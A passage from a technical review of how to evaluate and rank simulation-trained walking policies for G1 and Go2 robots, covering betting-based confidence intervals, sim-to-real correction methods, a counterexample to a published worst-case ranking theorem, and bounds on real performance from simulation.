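The factor κ, which is at most 1, makes the bets more cautious. An established version by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas estimates m and v from the trials so far, so its first bets are based on almost no data. Chen and Weng instead take the predictions of m and v from a set of simulators, which they call a bank.

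Suppose the bank predicts a failure rate of 10%. Outcomes are 0 or 1, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Against the 30% candidate with κ = 0.65, the rule gives 0.65 × (−0.2) / 0.13 = −1, the smaller stake in the example. With κ = 1, it gives −1.54, which is beyond the limit of −1.43, so the program cuts it to just inside the limit. That stake is too large even if the prediction is exactly right, because at a true rate of 10%, wealth grows fastest in the long run with a stake of about −0.95. A κ well below 1 is therefore sensible for rare failures.

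The program combines the simulators' predictions in a weighted average. All simulators start with equal weight, and after each trial the program raises the weight of those that gave the outcome a higher probability. It calculates that probability by treating each simulator's prediction as a normal distribution with the simulator's mean and variance. A learning rate η controls how fast the weights change.

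With η = 1 and two simulators that predict failure rates of 10% and 40%, five trials without a failure raise the weight of the 10% simulator from 50% to 98%. One failure then cuts it to 64%. This moves the average prediction back towards 40%, so the next stakes are more cautious.

The simulators influence only the stakes, which the program sets before it sees each outcome, and only robot trials change the wealth. If the candidate is the true average, the game stays fair even when every simulator is wrong, so the 95% guarantee still holds. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, so the wealth grows slowly and the interval stays wide. By contrast, the method of Vincent and colleagues needs a correct limit on the gap between simulation and reality.

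Chen and Weng also prove limits on how far the gambler's wealth can fall behind that of a gambler who uses Kelly's rule with the true mean and variance. The shortfall depends mainly on how close the best simulator in the bank comes to those values. Adding simulators makes a close match more likely, and the part of the shortfall that comes from finding it grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 3 simulators to 756 multiplies that part by six. Chen and Weng recommend a large, varied bank when little is known about the robot. If a reasonable simulator already exists, they suggest using a few clearly different variants of it.

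In an earlier paper, Chen and colleagues used similar bets to produce a single estimate without an interval. Their method averages the robot outcomes, giving more weight to trials with larger bets. This beats an ordinary average only if the weighting reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it adds. They tested it on a G1 walking policy, with one MuJoCo simulation in place of the real robot and ten variants with other settings as the bank. The variants often gave worse estimates than a bank of made-up distributions in the first few trials, but better ones later.

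### Results on the G1 and Go2

For the certificates, Chen and Weng used a joystick to drive a real G1 running GR00T, a ready-made walking controller. They used motion capture to measure how closely the robot followed the commanded speeds. Three MuJoCo versions of the robot, which differed in settings such as joint damping, worked about as well as much larger banks of made-up distributions and narrowed the interval faster at the start.

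The Go2 experiment reused recorded outcomes from a push-over test. A 500 g steel ball swung on a pendulum into the standing robot, and the researchers measured how far the robot had shifted and turned once it was stable again. They had no simulator of this test, so they used made-up distributions for the bank, and the gain came from better betting rather than from simulating the robot. Made-up distributions can work because the method needs only a mean and a variance from each simulator, and a dense enough list of such pairs will include some near the true values.

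Over these and other tests, the certificates were 51.6% narrower on average than those from nine other methods. With at most 30 trials they were 32% narrower, and with at most 10 only 10% narrower. An interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so narrowing it by 32% would otherwise take slightly more than twice as many trials. The average somewhat overstates the method's advantage because some of the alternatives give very wide intervals. Hoeffding's inequality, for instance, gives an interval 0.50 wide after 30 trials on a scale from 0 to 1.

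The quality of the bank mattered a lot. A deliberately biased bank of seven distributions still narrowed the interval by 22.9% on average, but the spread was ±60%, so it sometimes widened the interval. The averages leave out the t-test, which sometimes gave narrower intervals but can't guarantee 95% coverage in small samples. If a robot passes all five of its pass-or-fail trials, for example, the standard deviation is zero and the t-test's interval shrinks to a failure rate of exactly 0%.

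Nobody knows the true average for the real robots, so those experiments could compare the intervals' widths but couldn't check whether the intervals contained it. The evidence that they do comes from the proof and from tests with artificial data. Chen and Weng also evaluated fixed controllers and did not choose among checkpoints. Narrower intervals should make it easier to choose a walking policy, but how many trials they would save is still unknown.

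### Pairing robot trials with simulated ones

Simulated outcomes can also enter the estimate itself, as long as robot trials correct their errors. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They repeat each robot trial in simulation, with the same object in the same place, and run many more trials in simulation only. The estimate is

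average of all simulated outcomes + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose the simulated trials average 0.80, and the paired trials average 0.78 in simulation and 0.70 on the robot. The paired trials differ by 0.08, so the estimate for the robot is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. The extra simulated trials help because they cover many more situations than the robot could.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on robot arms that pick up toy kitchen items. For one policy, the paired real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 robot trials and 700 additional simulations, the average width of a 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. SureSim saved over 25% of the hardware work needed to get intervals that narrow from robot trials alone. A second policy had a correlation of 0.59, and SureSim saved slightly more than 20%. When they dropped one of that policy's starting positions,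 the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim saved nothing.

If real and simulated outcomes have the same variance σ² and a correlation of c, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − c), which is below σ² only if c is above 0.5. With a weaker correlation, correcting the simulator takes more trials than measuring the robot directly. This correlation is across individual trials of one policy, so a simulator that ranks policies well can still have a correlation below 0.5.

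Even a successful application leaves too much uncertainty to rank similar checkpoints. An interval 0.160 wide after 60 trials is more than three times the 0.05 difference between 90% and 95% success.

Pairing is also awkward for a walking robot, since its exact posture and footing at the start affect what follows. Chen and Weng managed it for the G1 by replaying the recorded joystick commands in MuJoCo. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids pairs by training a network to predict the real outcome from a description of the situation, such as a photograph of the starting position. The estimate is the average prediction over many untested situations, plus the average prediction error in the real trials. Each trial's outcome is compared with the prediction of a network that did not train on that trial, so errors in the network don't bias the estimate.

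One of Luo and colleagues' experiments resembles the checkpoint problem. They trained six versions of a driving policy on growing amounts of data and used 1,000 results from each of the first five to help evaluate the sixth, for which they had only 200. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, which narrows an interval by about 22%. A laboratory could reuse the trials of earlier checkpoints in the same way. But they used a driving simulator in place of real roads, and their intervals are reliable only for large samples. With 10 or 30 trials of a walking robot, the betting method has the stronger guarantee.

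### Independent trials, wear and fixed policies

All these methods assume that one trial doesn't affect the next. On a robot, it often does, because motors heat up, batteries drain and joints loosen. In their arm experiments, Chen and colleagues therefore restarted the robot and let it cool for at least 60 seconds as part of each trial. They needed 119 such trials to estimate the true average error to within 13%. Inami and colleagues' G1 overheated while running, so a series of long walks would need similar breaks.

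Wear is harder to undo. After several hundred trials and a few falls, the robot may no longer walk as it did at the start, so a policy no longer has a single average performance to estimate. Wear can also make a comparison unfair if one policy gets all the early trials and another all the late ones. Nai and colleagues switched between the old and new policies every 80 seconds on the same Go1, which spreads heating and battery drain more evenly between them. Running the trials in random order would do the same for a longer shortlist.

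A certificate also covers only the conditions of the trials. If every trial takes place on a dry laboratory floor with one G1, the 95% does not apply to wet tiles or to another G1 with a slightly different sensor calibration.

The certificate also applies to only one fixed policy, so a policy that is trained further needs new trials. As with ordinary trials, choosing the best of several policies by their certificates requires a stricter standard or new trials of the chosen policy.

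### Shared tests for legged robots

Laboratories can compare their results only if they run the same test. For decades, researchers checked a legged robot's balance by pushing it by hand, kicking it or pulling it with a rope, all of which are hard to repeat exactly. The pendulum test on the Go2 follows a draft method that ASTM has been developing since June 2023. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) gives the lack of any standard in the area as the reason for the project and lists Bowen Weng as its technical contact.

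Even a controlled push varies from trial to trial. The Go2 always started with its feet in the same places, but its controller held the body slightly differently each time, so the ball hit a different spot. This variation is part of what the test measures and a reason to repeat the push many times. The test also records distances and angles, which can distinguish two policies in fewer trials than counting falls.

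In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a set of basic movement and handling tasks for humanoid robots. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* describes the DARPA Robotics Challenge, for which NIST designed tests in 2013 and 2014, as the last rigorous comparison of humanoids. According to The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026), Aaron Prather, a director at ASTM, said on LinkedIn that the industry still had no agreed way to measure what these robots can do. NIST plans to give test equipment to some US manufacturers and regional test centres, and to publish combined results.

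The tasks represent the minimum a buyer should expect from a commercial humanoid, so most checkpoints from a good training run might pass them all. The equipment could still help a laboratory choose one. NIST plans to publish 3D models of it, so the laboratory could run every checkpoint on the simulated course, then test a shortlist on the real one.

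## Does the worst-case score rank policies better on the robot?

Khor and Weng support the worst-case score with a theorem and with tests on a real G1. The theorem concerns any two policies whose real performance differs. If policy 1 earns the higher average reward on the robot, they state that

P(score₁ > score₂) ≥ P(mean₁ > mean₂)

Here the means are the plain simulated averages, and the scores are the worst-case averages with the same radius k. The probabilities presumably cover the simulator's unknown errors. In words, the worst-case score is at least as likely as the simulated average to rank the better policy first. They add that it is typically more likely to do so, that the improvement holds for every k, and that the simulator need not be accurate.

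The worst-case score can't rank policies better than the simulated average in every case. With a perfect simulator, the simulated averages equal the real ones and rank every pair of policies correctly. The worst-case score reverses some of those pairs, as it must to be more useful than the average, and it would be wrong about each pair it reverses.

Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal, but we can find where the proof fails using only the paper's definitions. We can test it on policies A and B from the earlier example. A earns 0.95 or 0.85 with equal probability, and B earns 1.0 in 95% of cases and 0.2 in the other 5%.

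### Reweighting can raise the variance

The proof begins with the claim that the reward varies less under the worst-case distribution ρ than under the simulated distribution q. Khor and Weng reason that the reweighting makes high rewards rarer and so moves probability towards the mean. That is true if the policy rarely earns high rewards. But a trained walking policy may well earn a high reward most of the time and a very low one occasionally, and then making high rewards rarer moves probability away from the mean.

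B is such a policy. If its bad state takes up a share b of the time, the variance of its reward is

0.8² × b × (1 − b)

In simulation, b is 0.05 and the variance is 0.030. A radius of about 1.3 raises b to 0.30 and the variance to 0.134, more than four times its simulation value.

The same thing happens to any policy with rare, bad moments. As long as the simple formula for the score holds, the variance under ρ is

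σ² × (1 − k − √k × skewness)

where skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by σ³. It is negative when the unusual rewards are the low ones. The variance rises whenever the skewness is below −√k. A has a skewness of zero, so its variance falls. B has a skewness of −4.1, so its variance rises at every radius up to 17.

Khor and Weng say that the variance also fell in their experiments. This is quite possible, because a large radius puts most of the weight on the worst states, whose rewards may be similar. But the theorem requires the variance to fall for every policy and every radius.

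### A lower limit on the error is not a smaller error

From the variance, the proof moves to the error. For a distribution X, which is either q or ρ, it uses the bound

|E_p[ψ] − E_X[ψ]| ≤ C × √Var_X(ψ)

with a constant C that depends on the problem. Having argued that the variance is smaller under ρ, Khor and Weng conclude that the worst-case average lies closer to the robot's true average than the simulated one does. The conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who owes at most $100 may owe nothing, and someone who owes at most $50 may owe $40.

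With a perfect simulator, the simulated average has no error, while the worst-case average at k = 0.5 is too low by 0.035 for A and by 0.123 for B. C also differs between the two distributions. In the inequality from Kuhn and colleagues, C is the square root of the chi-squared divergence of p from X. When the simulator is perfect, this is zero for q and positive for ρ.

Of the two averages, the worst-case one is closer to the robot's real average only when the real average is below their midpoint. For B at k = 2.5, that midpoint is 0.822. The robot's real average would fall that low only if the bad state took up 22% of the time instead of 5%.

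A robot can also do better than its simulation. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, gave a G1 random speed commands and measured how badly it followed them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.47 in MuJoCo and 0.39 on the robot. Each figure is guaranteed only to within 0.078, so the true errors could be equal. If the difference is real, a worst-case correction would have moved the simulated estimate away from the robot's result.

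### Chebyshev's inequality does not compare rankings

To get from errors to rankings, Khor and Weng write Z for the difference between the two simulated averages and Z′ for the difference between the two scores. The order is right when the difference is positive. They infer from the smaller errors that Z′ varies less than Z, and apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its own average:

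P(|Z′ − E[Z′]| ≥ t) ≤ Var(Z′)/t²

The limit is lower for Z′, so they conclude that Z′ is positive at least as often as Z. This again assumes that a quantity is lower because its limit is lower. It also ignores the average of Z′. If that average is negative, Z′ gives the wrong order more often when it varies less. For B minus A with a perfect simulator and k = 0.5, Z is 0.060 and Z′ is −0.028.

Even if worst-case scores were closer to the policies' scores on the robot, they could still rank the policies in the wrong order. Suppose two policies average 0.80 and 0.78 on the robot. Simulated averages of 0.90 and 0.88 are each off by 0.10 but rank the policies correctly. Worst-case scores of 0.76 and 0.80 are off by only 0.04 and 0.02 but rank them incorrectly.

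The counterexample still holds when the simulator is inexact. Suppose B is in its bad state 5% of the time on the robot and between 4% and 6% of the time in the simulator. Suppose also that A gets its lower reward 50% of the time on the robot and between 45% and 55% of the time in the simulator. B's simulated average is then at least 0.952 and A's is at most 0.905, so the simulated averages always rank the pair correctly. At k = 0.5, B's score is at most 0.857 and A's is at least 0.860, so the score always ranks them wrongly. The theorem requires the score to be at least as likely as the simulated average to rank the pair correctly, but here those probabilities are 0 and 1, so the theorem is false as stated.

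### When the score would help

A weaker statement does hold, and it shows what the score relies on. Multiplying the weight of each simulated state by p/q turns the simulated average into the real one. The change in the average is therefore the covariance, under q, between p/q and the reward. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of p/q is the square root of the chi-squared divergence of p from q. So, provided that the robot visits only states that also occur in the simulator,

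real average = μ − c × σ

c = −(correlation of p/q with reward) × √(chi-squared divergence of p from q)

c is the performance a policy loses on the robot for each unit of its simulated standard deviation, σ. The score is μ − √k × σ. If every policy has the same positive c, the score with k = c² equals each policy's real average performance, so it ranks them perfectly.

The invented three-state policy described earlier averages 0.945 in simulation and 0.875 on the robot, and its c is 0.41. With a radius of 0.17, its worst-case score would therefore equal its average on the robot. The actual divergence is slightly larger, 0.21, because the real change in the states was not quite the most harmful possible.

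For A and B, the value of c decides which ranking is right:

| Loss c, the same for both | Real average of A | Real average of B | Better policy | Simulated average | Score at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.960 | B | right | wrong |
| 0.3 | 0.885 | 0.908 | B | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.786 | A | wrong | right |

The two policies tie at c = 0.48. When c is higher than that, any radius k above 0.23 ranks them correctly, so k doesn't have to match c² closely. This matters on a training plateau, where the averages are nearly equal. The earlier pair of checkpoints had averages of 0.900 and 0.905 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10, so the steadier one is better on the robot whenever c exceeds 0.1. A radius of 2.5 could give both checkpoints scores that are far too low and still rank them correctly.

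The score therefore assumes that policies that vary more in simulation lose more on the robot. This is plausible, except for gaits that exploit faulty physics in the simulator. Anyone who has run a group of policies on a robot can test the assumption by plotting each policy's loss against its simulated standard deviation. Points close to a rising line through zero would support the score, and the slope of the line would estimate √k. Points with no clear trend would mean that the simulated standard deviation predicts the loss poorly.

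### Thirteen policies stepping in place

Khor and Weng tested policies from their two G1 training runs on the robot, one group of 13 on a flat floor and another group of five on rough ground. They ran each policy until its average reward was precise enough, ranked each group by these averages, and used Spearman's coefficient to compare the robot rankings with those from simulation.

On the flat floor, the robot stepped in place. The reward was the six-term one described earlier, which Khor and Weng call the performance reward. They compared four ways of predicting the ranking:

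| Predictor | Correlation with the robot ranking |
|---|---|
| Average reward during training, in Isaac Gym | negative |
| Average reward in MuJoCo with a trained attacker | below 0.25 |
| Average reward in MuJoCo | below 0.25, slightly above the attacker test |
| Worst-case score from the plain MuJoCo runs | up to 0.55, at k = 2.5 |

Khor and Weng trained an attacker for each policy, following the method of Shi and colleagues, and let it push on all the joints and body parts with limited force. In the one attacked run whose joint movements they plot, the policy didn't last the ten seconds it managed in the other tests. An average reward from such short runs may be a poor guide to how a policy performs on a robot stepping calmly on a level floor.

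The poor result for training reward agrees with Zhou and colleagues, who found no relation between training reward and success in a second simulator. But testing in a second simulator can also be unreliable. These policies were trained in Isaac Gym, and a sim-to-sim test in plain MuJoCo hardly predicted their order on the robot.

The score matched or outperformed the other predictors at every radius Khor and Weng tried. At k = 0 it equals the plain MuJoCo average, so the improvement over that average comes entirely from the penalty on low-reward states. This fits the idea that steadier policies lost less performance on the robot.

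### Five policies on foam, baseballs and frisbees

For the rough ground, Khor and Weng laid out baseballs, frisbees and foam pads of different thicknesses, which made the floor uneven, soft and slippery. They tested fewer policies there because falls were more likely. In MuJoCo, they applied random forces of up to 20 newtons to the simulated robot's ankles and feet instead of modeling the objects.

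Under the performance reward, the average in this disturbed simulation ranked the five policies in the same order as their performance on the robot, a correlation of 1.0. The worst-case score also reached 1.0 at every radius they tried. A random order would match perfectly one time in 120, so this is the least likely of their results to be luck. It supports using the plain simulated average as much as using the worst-case score.

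Oddly, simulation predicted the policies' ranking perfectly on rough ground, even though it contained none of the objects, but barely predicted it on a flat floor. One explanation is that nearly any converged policy can step in place, whereas on rough ground the differences between policies may be larger than the simulator's errors. Khor and Weng attribute the agreement between simulation and robot to the reward, which balances stability, efficiency and posture.

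They then looked for a case where simulation and robot disagreed, and found one by reducing the reward to two terms, for an upright torso and slow torso rotation. Under this stability reward, the results were:

| Simulation used | Simulated average | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo with random forces | −0.3 | always positive, up to 0.9 |
| MuJoCo without forces | −0.3 | 0.3 |

At k = 6 the two scores were 0.9 and 0.3. The improvement from −0.3 to 0.9 is the paper's most striking result, but Khor and Weng don't explain it convincingly. They plot one policy's hip movement and argue that the simulation without forces should predict performance on rough ground better, because the random forces make the joints move irregularly, unlike the real robot's. But the two simulated averages did equally badly, and the score from the simulation with forces did much better.

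### How much weight the correlations can bear

The best correlation, 0.55, is just below the 0.560 needed for significance at the two-sided 5% level with 13 policies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.85, which includes the correlations that the plain simulated average could have had.

Showing that the worst-case score beats the simulated average is even harder. If the average had a correlation of 0.20 with the robot ranking, and the two simulated rankings had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the standard test for comparing such correlations would give p ≈ 0.2. The same difference could be significant if the two simulated rankings were much more alike.

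The five-policy results are weaker. A correlation of 0.9 has a two-sided p-value of 0.083. About a third of random orders give a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and another third give 0.3 or higher, so the change from −0.3 to 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

These p-values also assume that the radius was fixed beforehand, but Khor and Weng picked 2.5 and 6 from a range of radii afterwards. With 13 policies, a useless score would reach 0.55 about 2.6% of the time. If trying the range of radii counted as three independent attempts, the best of the three would reach 0.55 7.6% of the time. With five policies, the best of three would reach 0.9 about 12% of the time. The number of independent attempts is hard to know because neighbouring radii give similar rankings.

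The choice of radius can't fully explain the worst-case score's advantage, since the score did at least as well as the plain average at every radius tested. The choice probably exaggerates the size of the improvement more than it affects which score does better.

The true correlations could be higher than the reported ones, because measurement error on the robot tends to lower the reported ones. In the rough-ground comparison under the stability reward, Khor and Weng allowed each policy's average on the robot a margin of error of 3%, or a standard error of about 1.5%. If the policies' true averages had a standard deviation of about 1.5%, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured order.

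Repeating the robot tests might also rank the policies differently. Weng and colleagues, including Khor, point out that stopping at a set half-width makes an average accurate but doesn't ensure that a second test gives the same result. In one of their experiments, an industrial arm and a G1 each moved a hand away from a point and back 250 times per test. The arm's average error was 0.017 mm in all three of its tests, while the G1's average clearly differed across its three.

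The experiments are encouraging but prove little. They involve only one robot, one training program, two seeds and 18 policies. RoboGauge's ranking evidence is also thin, because it covers only four policies from different training methods, but the order of its scores at least didn't depend on a setting chosen afterwards.

### Little use since 2025

No other group appears to have repeated the G1 tests or used the score to choose a policy. Weng and colleagues cite the paper, but only for the tracking errors that arise when a policy has no measurement of the robot's own speed.

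Weng's laboratory has since turned to methods that rely on robot trials. In its two papers on betting, Chen and colleagues and Chen and Weng discuss how simulation can help to predict real performance, but neither paper uses or mentions the worst-case score. This isn't evidence that the score failed, because the betting methods measure how well one fixed policy performs, whereas the score ranks many policies before anyone runs them on the robot. But a laboratory with several hundred checkpoints and a working G1 still has only one set of results for judging the score.

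### A test that would decide

A convincing test would fix the radius before the first robot trial. One way is to use the values already published, 2.5 and 6, and count both results. Another is to choose k on one set of policies and test it on a new set.

All the candidates should come from the plateau, because weak early policies inflate the correlation. *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (2026) tested 25 simulation-trained controllers on a powered leg for each of three people with an above-knee amputation, and found that simulated and real performance were highly correlated. But the researchers had deliberately mixed controllers from the plateau with poor ones from early training, so part of the correlation reflects how easy it is to tell the two groups apart. The controller that worked best on the hardware ranked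 third, fifth and fourth in simulation for the three people, so choosing the top-ranked controller would have missed it every time, though a shortlist of five would have included it.

The number of checkpoints matters more than the precision of each measurement. Weng and colleagues ran two tests of how well a single G1 policy followed commands, one with 222 trials and the other with 240. The shorter test took one day and the longer one took three, including time to warm up the robot, calibrate the cameras and keep the battery charged. At that rate, testing 100 checkpoints would take 100 to 300 days.

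Testing a ranking takes much less data. Suppose the worst-case score has a true correlation of 0.5 with real performance, the plain average has a true correlation of 0.2, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Suppose also that results vary twice as much between trials of one checkpoint as between checkpoints. Running about 100 checkpoints for 16 trials each would then give an 80% chance of detecting that the worst-case score is the better predictor. That is 1,600 trials, or about 53 hours at two minutes each. Kim and colleagues ran 1,800 trials on a robot arm, so this number is realistic, though a walking robot wears faster and can fall.

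The 100 checkpoints should come from several runs, because neighbouring checkpoints in one run may share strengths and weaknesses. Ten seeds with ten widely spaced checkpoints each would show whether the score ranks policies well within a run as well as between runs. The analysis would have to treat checkpoints from the same run as related.

The test also needs more than one robot, because two G1s can differ in sensor calibration, joint wear and motor friction, and a policy that suits one may not suit the other. If two robots rank the same checkpoints quite differently, no score from a single simulator can predict both rankings well. Repeating all the trials on three robots would take 160 hours, but dividing the 16 trials among the three robots would add no trials and still show any large disagreements.

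Some checkpoints will perform too similarly to rank. In *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks robot policies by testing them until the order is clear enough, 50 hardware trials each were not enough to separate two robot-arm policies on one task. The robot ranking should record such pairs as ties, so that a score gets no credit or penalty for how it orders them. The trials should run in random order so that wear on the robot doesn't consistently favor some checkpoints, and the operators shouldn't know which checkpoints score well.

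The comparison should include the simulated average, the average minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, a second-simulator test and a random pick. It should also report the real performance of the policy each method picks, since that is the one a laboratory would load. Publishing every checkpoint's simulated average, simulated standard deviation and real average would let others estimate c for each policy and check whether the erratic ones lose more performance on the robot.

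## When a simulated worst case bounds real performance

A laboratory about to load a policy onto a robot may want a lower bound on the policy's real performance as well as a ranking. Khor and Weng's score appears to provide one, because it is the lowest average reward over a range of state distributions. But a score can be a valid lower bound for every policy and still rank the policies wrongly, as this one does for policies A and B at k = 0.5 when the simulator is perfect.

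*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between simulated and real physics and sensing, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does in the two settings. Deriving a bound on the performance gap requires assuming a limit on the reality gap, so the bound is only as reliable as that assumption.

### The real distribution must lie within the radius

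The real average can't be lower than the score if the robot's distribution p lies within radius k of q, because the score already accounts for p. Outside that radius, the score may still be below the real average, but this isn't guaranteed.

For the invented three-state policy, the chi-squared divergence of p from q is 0.21. A radius of 0.25 includes p, and the score of 0.859 is below the real average of 0.875. A radius of 0.1 excludes p, and the score rises to 0.891, so using it as a lower bound would overestimate the robot's average performance.

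No radius is large enough if the robot visits states that never occur in simulation, because the divergence is then infinite. Suppose policy A, which never falls in the simulator, spends 10% of its time on the real robot lying on the floor with a reward of 0. Its real average is 0.81, but its score stays at or above 0.85 for every k. Such falls happen in practice. For example, Inami and colleagues' G1 fell when its motors overheated.

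It is enough for the two distributions of reward to lie within k of each other, because the score depends only on how often each reward occurs. If the simulator leaves out a soft floor, the bound still holds as long as the robot earns the same rewards on that floor about as often as it did in simulation.

The engineer also has to know the radius, which takes robot data. Suppose a policy falls in 0.1% of simulated trials. After 30 robot trials without a fall, the real fall rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, and the radius would have to be 8.8 to cover that rate. After 299 trials without a fall, the upper limit is 1% and a radius of 0.08 is enough. But those trials already give the 1% limit, so the worst-case calculation adds nothing. Measuring the radius saves trials only if the radius measured for one policy also holds for others.

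Finally, q has to be accurate. If the simulated sample happens to contain no falls, the score can be too high to serve as a lower bound on real performance.

### How far the average can move

The total variation distance between p and q is half the sum of |p(s) − q(s)| over all states. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. If ψ lies between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most this distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the distance in turn by the KL divergence, so

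|E_p[ψ] − E_q[ψ]| ≤ √(KL/2)

For the three-state policy, the averages differ by 0.07, the total variation distance is 0.10 and Pinsker's limit is 0.18.

A KL divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 0.1. A radius of k permits a KL divergence of up to ln(1 + k), so the radii that did well in Khor and Weng's ranking tests allow much larger differences, up to 0.79 at k = 2.5 and 0.99 at k = 6. On a scale from 0 to 1, these limits leave almost every value possible.

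Pinsker's inequality causes only part of this looseness. The chi-squared limit itself allows a difference of up to k/(1 + k) when k is at least 1, which is 0.86 at k = 6. A policy that fails in one-seventh of simulated trials could reach that difference, because a 100% failure rate on the robot would still be within the radius.

The worst-case score does better than either formula because it uses the policy's own rewards. But at k = 6, a policy that fails in 1% of simulated trials could still fail in 25% of real ones. A radius that is useful for ranking policies can therefore be much too large to give a useful guarantee.

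### Small errors at every step

An engineer may know more about how accurately the simulator predicts the next fraction of a second than about the robot's long-run state distribution. The simulation lemma turns a limit on the one-step error into a limit on total reward. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh's work on efficient exploration.

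Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R and that each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. The discounted return is then at most R/(1 − γ). Suppose also that in every state, the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation. Let V(s) be the policy's real return from state s, V̂(s) its simulated return, and Δ the largest difference between them in any state. The reward in s is the same in both settings, so the difference comes from what happens next:

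V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × (real average of V − simulated average of V) + γ × (simulated average of V − V̂)

The averages are over the next state. The first bracket is at most εR/(1 − γ), because V lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ) and the two distributions differ by at most ε. The second is at most Δ. The same holds with the signs reversed, so Δ ≤ γεR/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives

Δ ≤ γεR/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, a one-step error of 0.001 can change the return by about 10% of its largest possible value, and an error of 0.01 by 99%.

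Lobel and Parr show that this proof overcounts. It assumes that the simulation can go wrong by another ε at every step without end, which eventually adds up to more than all of the probability. They track the overlap between the simulated and real distributions instead. At least a share 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)^t remains after t steps. As a share of the largest return, the limit becomes

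γε / (1 − γ + γε)

This gives 9% for an error of 0.001 and 50% for an error of 0.01.

This bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches it. Applied to walking, their case is a simulated robot that stays upright forever and a real one that falls with probability ε at each time step and never gets up. At 50 time steps per second and ε = 0.01, the real robot falls after two seconds on average, even though the simulator is 99% accurate at every step.

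*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how the simulator learns, not from sharper analysis of the gap. Still, a version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) helps by replacing the largest one-step error with the average over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the simulated model. A checkpoint whose gait stays within well-modelled states then gets a tighter bound than one whose gait doesn't.

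The lemma gives no useful limit on Khor and Weng's performance measure, a long-run average without discounting, because the tight limit approaches 100% for any ε above zero as γ approaches 1. For example, if the falling robot never gets up, it spends nearly all of a long enough run on the floor, however rarely it falls.

### Bounds from complete simulated runs

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, avoid step-by-step errors by giving each complete run a single cost. They treat the simulator as a source of independent random costs, so the statistics don't depend on the number of joints or the physics of contact.

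They give upper limits on four measures, each with a chosen error rate δ:

- The failure probability. If no run fails, the limit is the same as for an equal number of clean robot trials.
- The value-at-risk, which is a percentile of the cost. With 29 runs, the highest cost seen is a 95% upper limit on the 90th percentile.
- The mean. The calculation takes some weight away from the cheapest runs and gives it to the highest cost that is possible at all, which the engineer has to know. For 100 runs at 95% confidence, it moves 12% of the weight.
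- The conditional value-at-risk. The method is the same as for the mean, but limiting the average of the most expensive 10% takes at least 150 runs.

All four limits assume that the simulator matches reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that it never does, and they measure the mismatch by α, the most that the share of runs below any given cost can drop from simulation to the robot. The real failure rate therefore exceeds the simulated one by at most α.

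If the mismatch α is 0.05, the confidence in the 29-run percentile limit can drop from 95% to 77%. More simulation runs make this worse because they move the limit closer to the simulated percentile. With 1,000 runs, the same mismatch can reduce the confidence to almost zero.

The remedy is to include α in each limit. The percentile limit uses a percentile higher by α, the limit on the mean moves an extra share α of the weight to the highest possible cost, and the limit on the failure rate increases by α. Unlike a chi-squared radius, this allowance covers outcomes that never occurred in simulation, so it would cover policy A's unexpected falls if α were at least 0.10.

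Running more simulations does not reduce α. If a policy has no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3% in simulation and, with α = 0.05, 5.3% on the robot. A million clean runs would lower the robot limit only to 5.0%. About 55 clean robot trials also give 5.3%, without any assumption about the simulator. The simulated limit can therefore replace those trials only if the engineer has some other reason to believe that α is no more than 0.05.

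Vincent and colleagues concede that α may be hard to specify, and Chen and Weng point out that a cautious choice directly widens the interval. A lower limit requires a separate assumption about errors in the opposite direction.

Vincent and colleagues tested the limits on simulated walkers and swimmers from MuJoCo. For a simulated four-legged robot, they varied the starting positions more than the limit assumed. The corrected limits on the failure rate held at their stated confidence as long as the true increase stayed within α. But the test used a second set of simulated runs in place of real ones, so it supports the arithmetic but doesn't show which α is right for a real robot.

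### Correcting for the choice among policies

Because of the winner's curse, a limit that holds with 95% confidence for one policy does not hold with 95% confidence for the best-looking of many. Vincent and colleagues show that in the worst case, when all m policies are equally good, the confidence for the chosen one is (1 − δ)^m. For 13 policies with 95% limits, that is 51%. To restore the intended confidence, each policy's limit has to use a smaller error rate,

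1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

which statisticians call the Šidák correction. It assumes that each policy has its own independent runs. If every policy faces the same set of random conditions, Vincent and colleagues advise the slightly more cautious Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by m.

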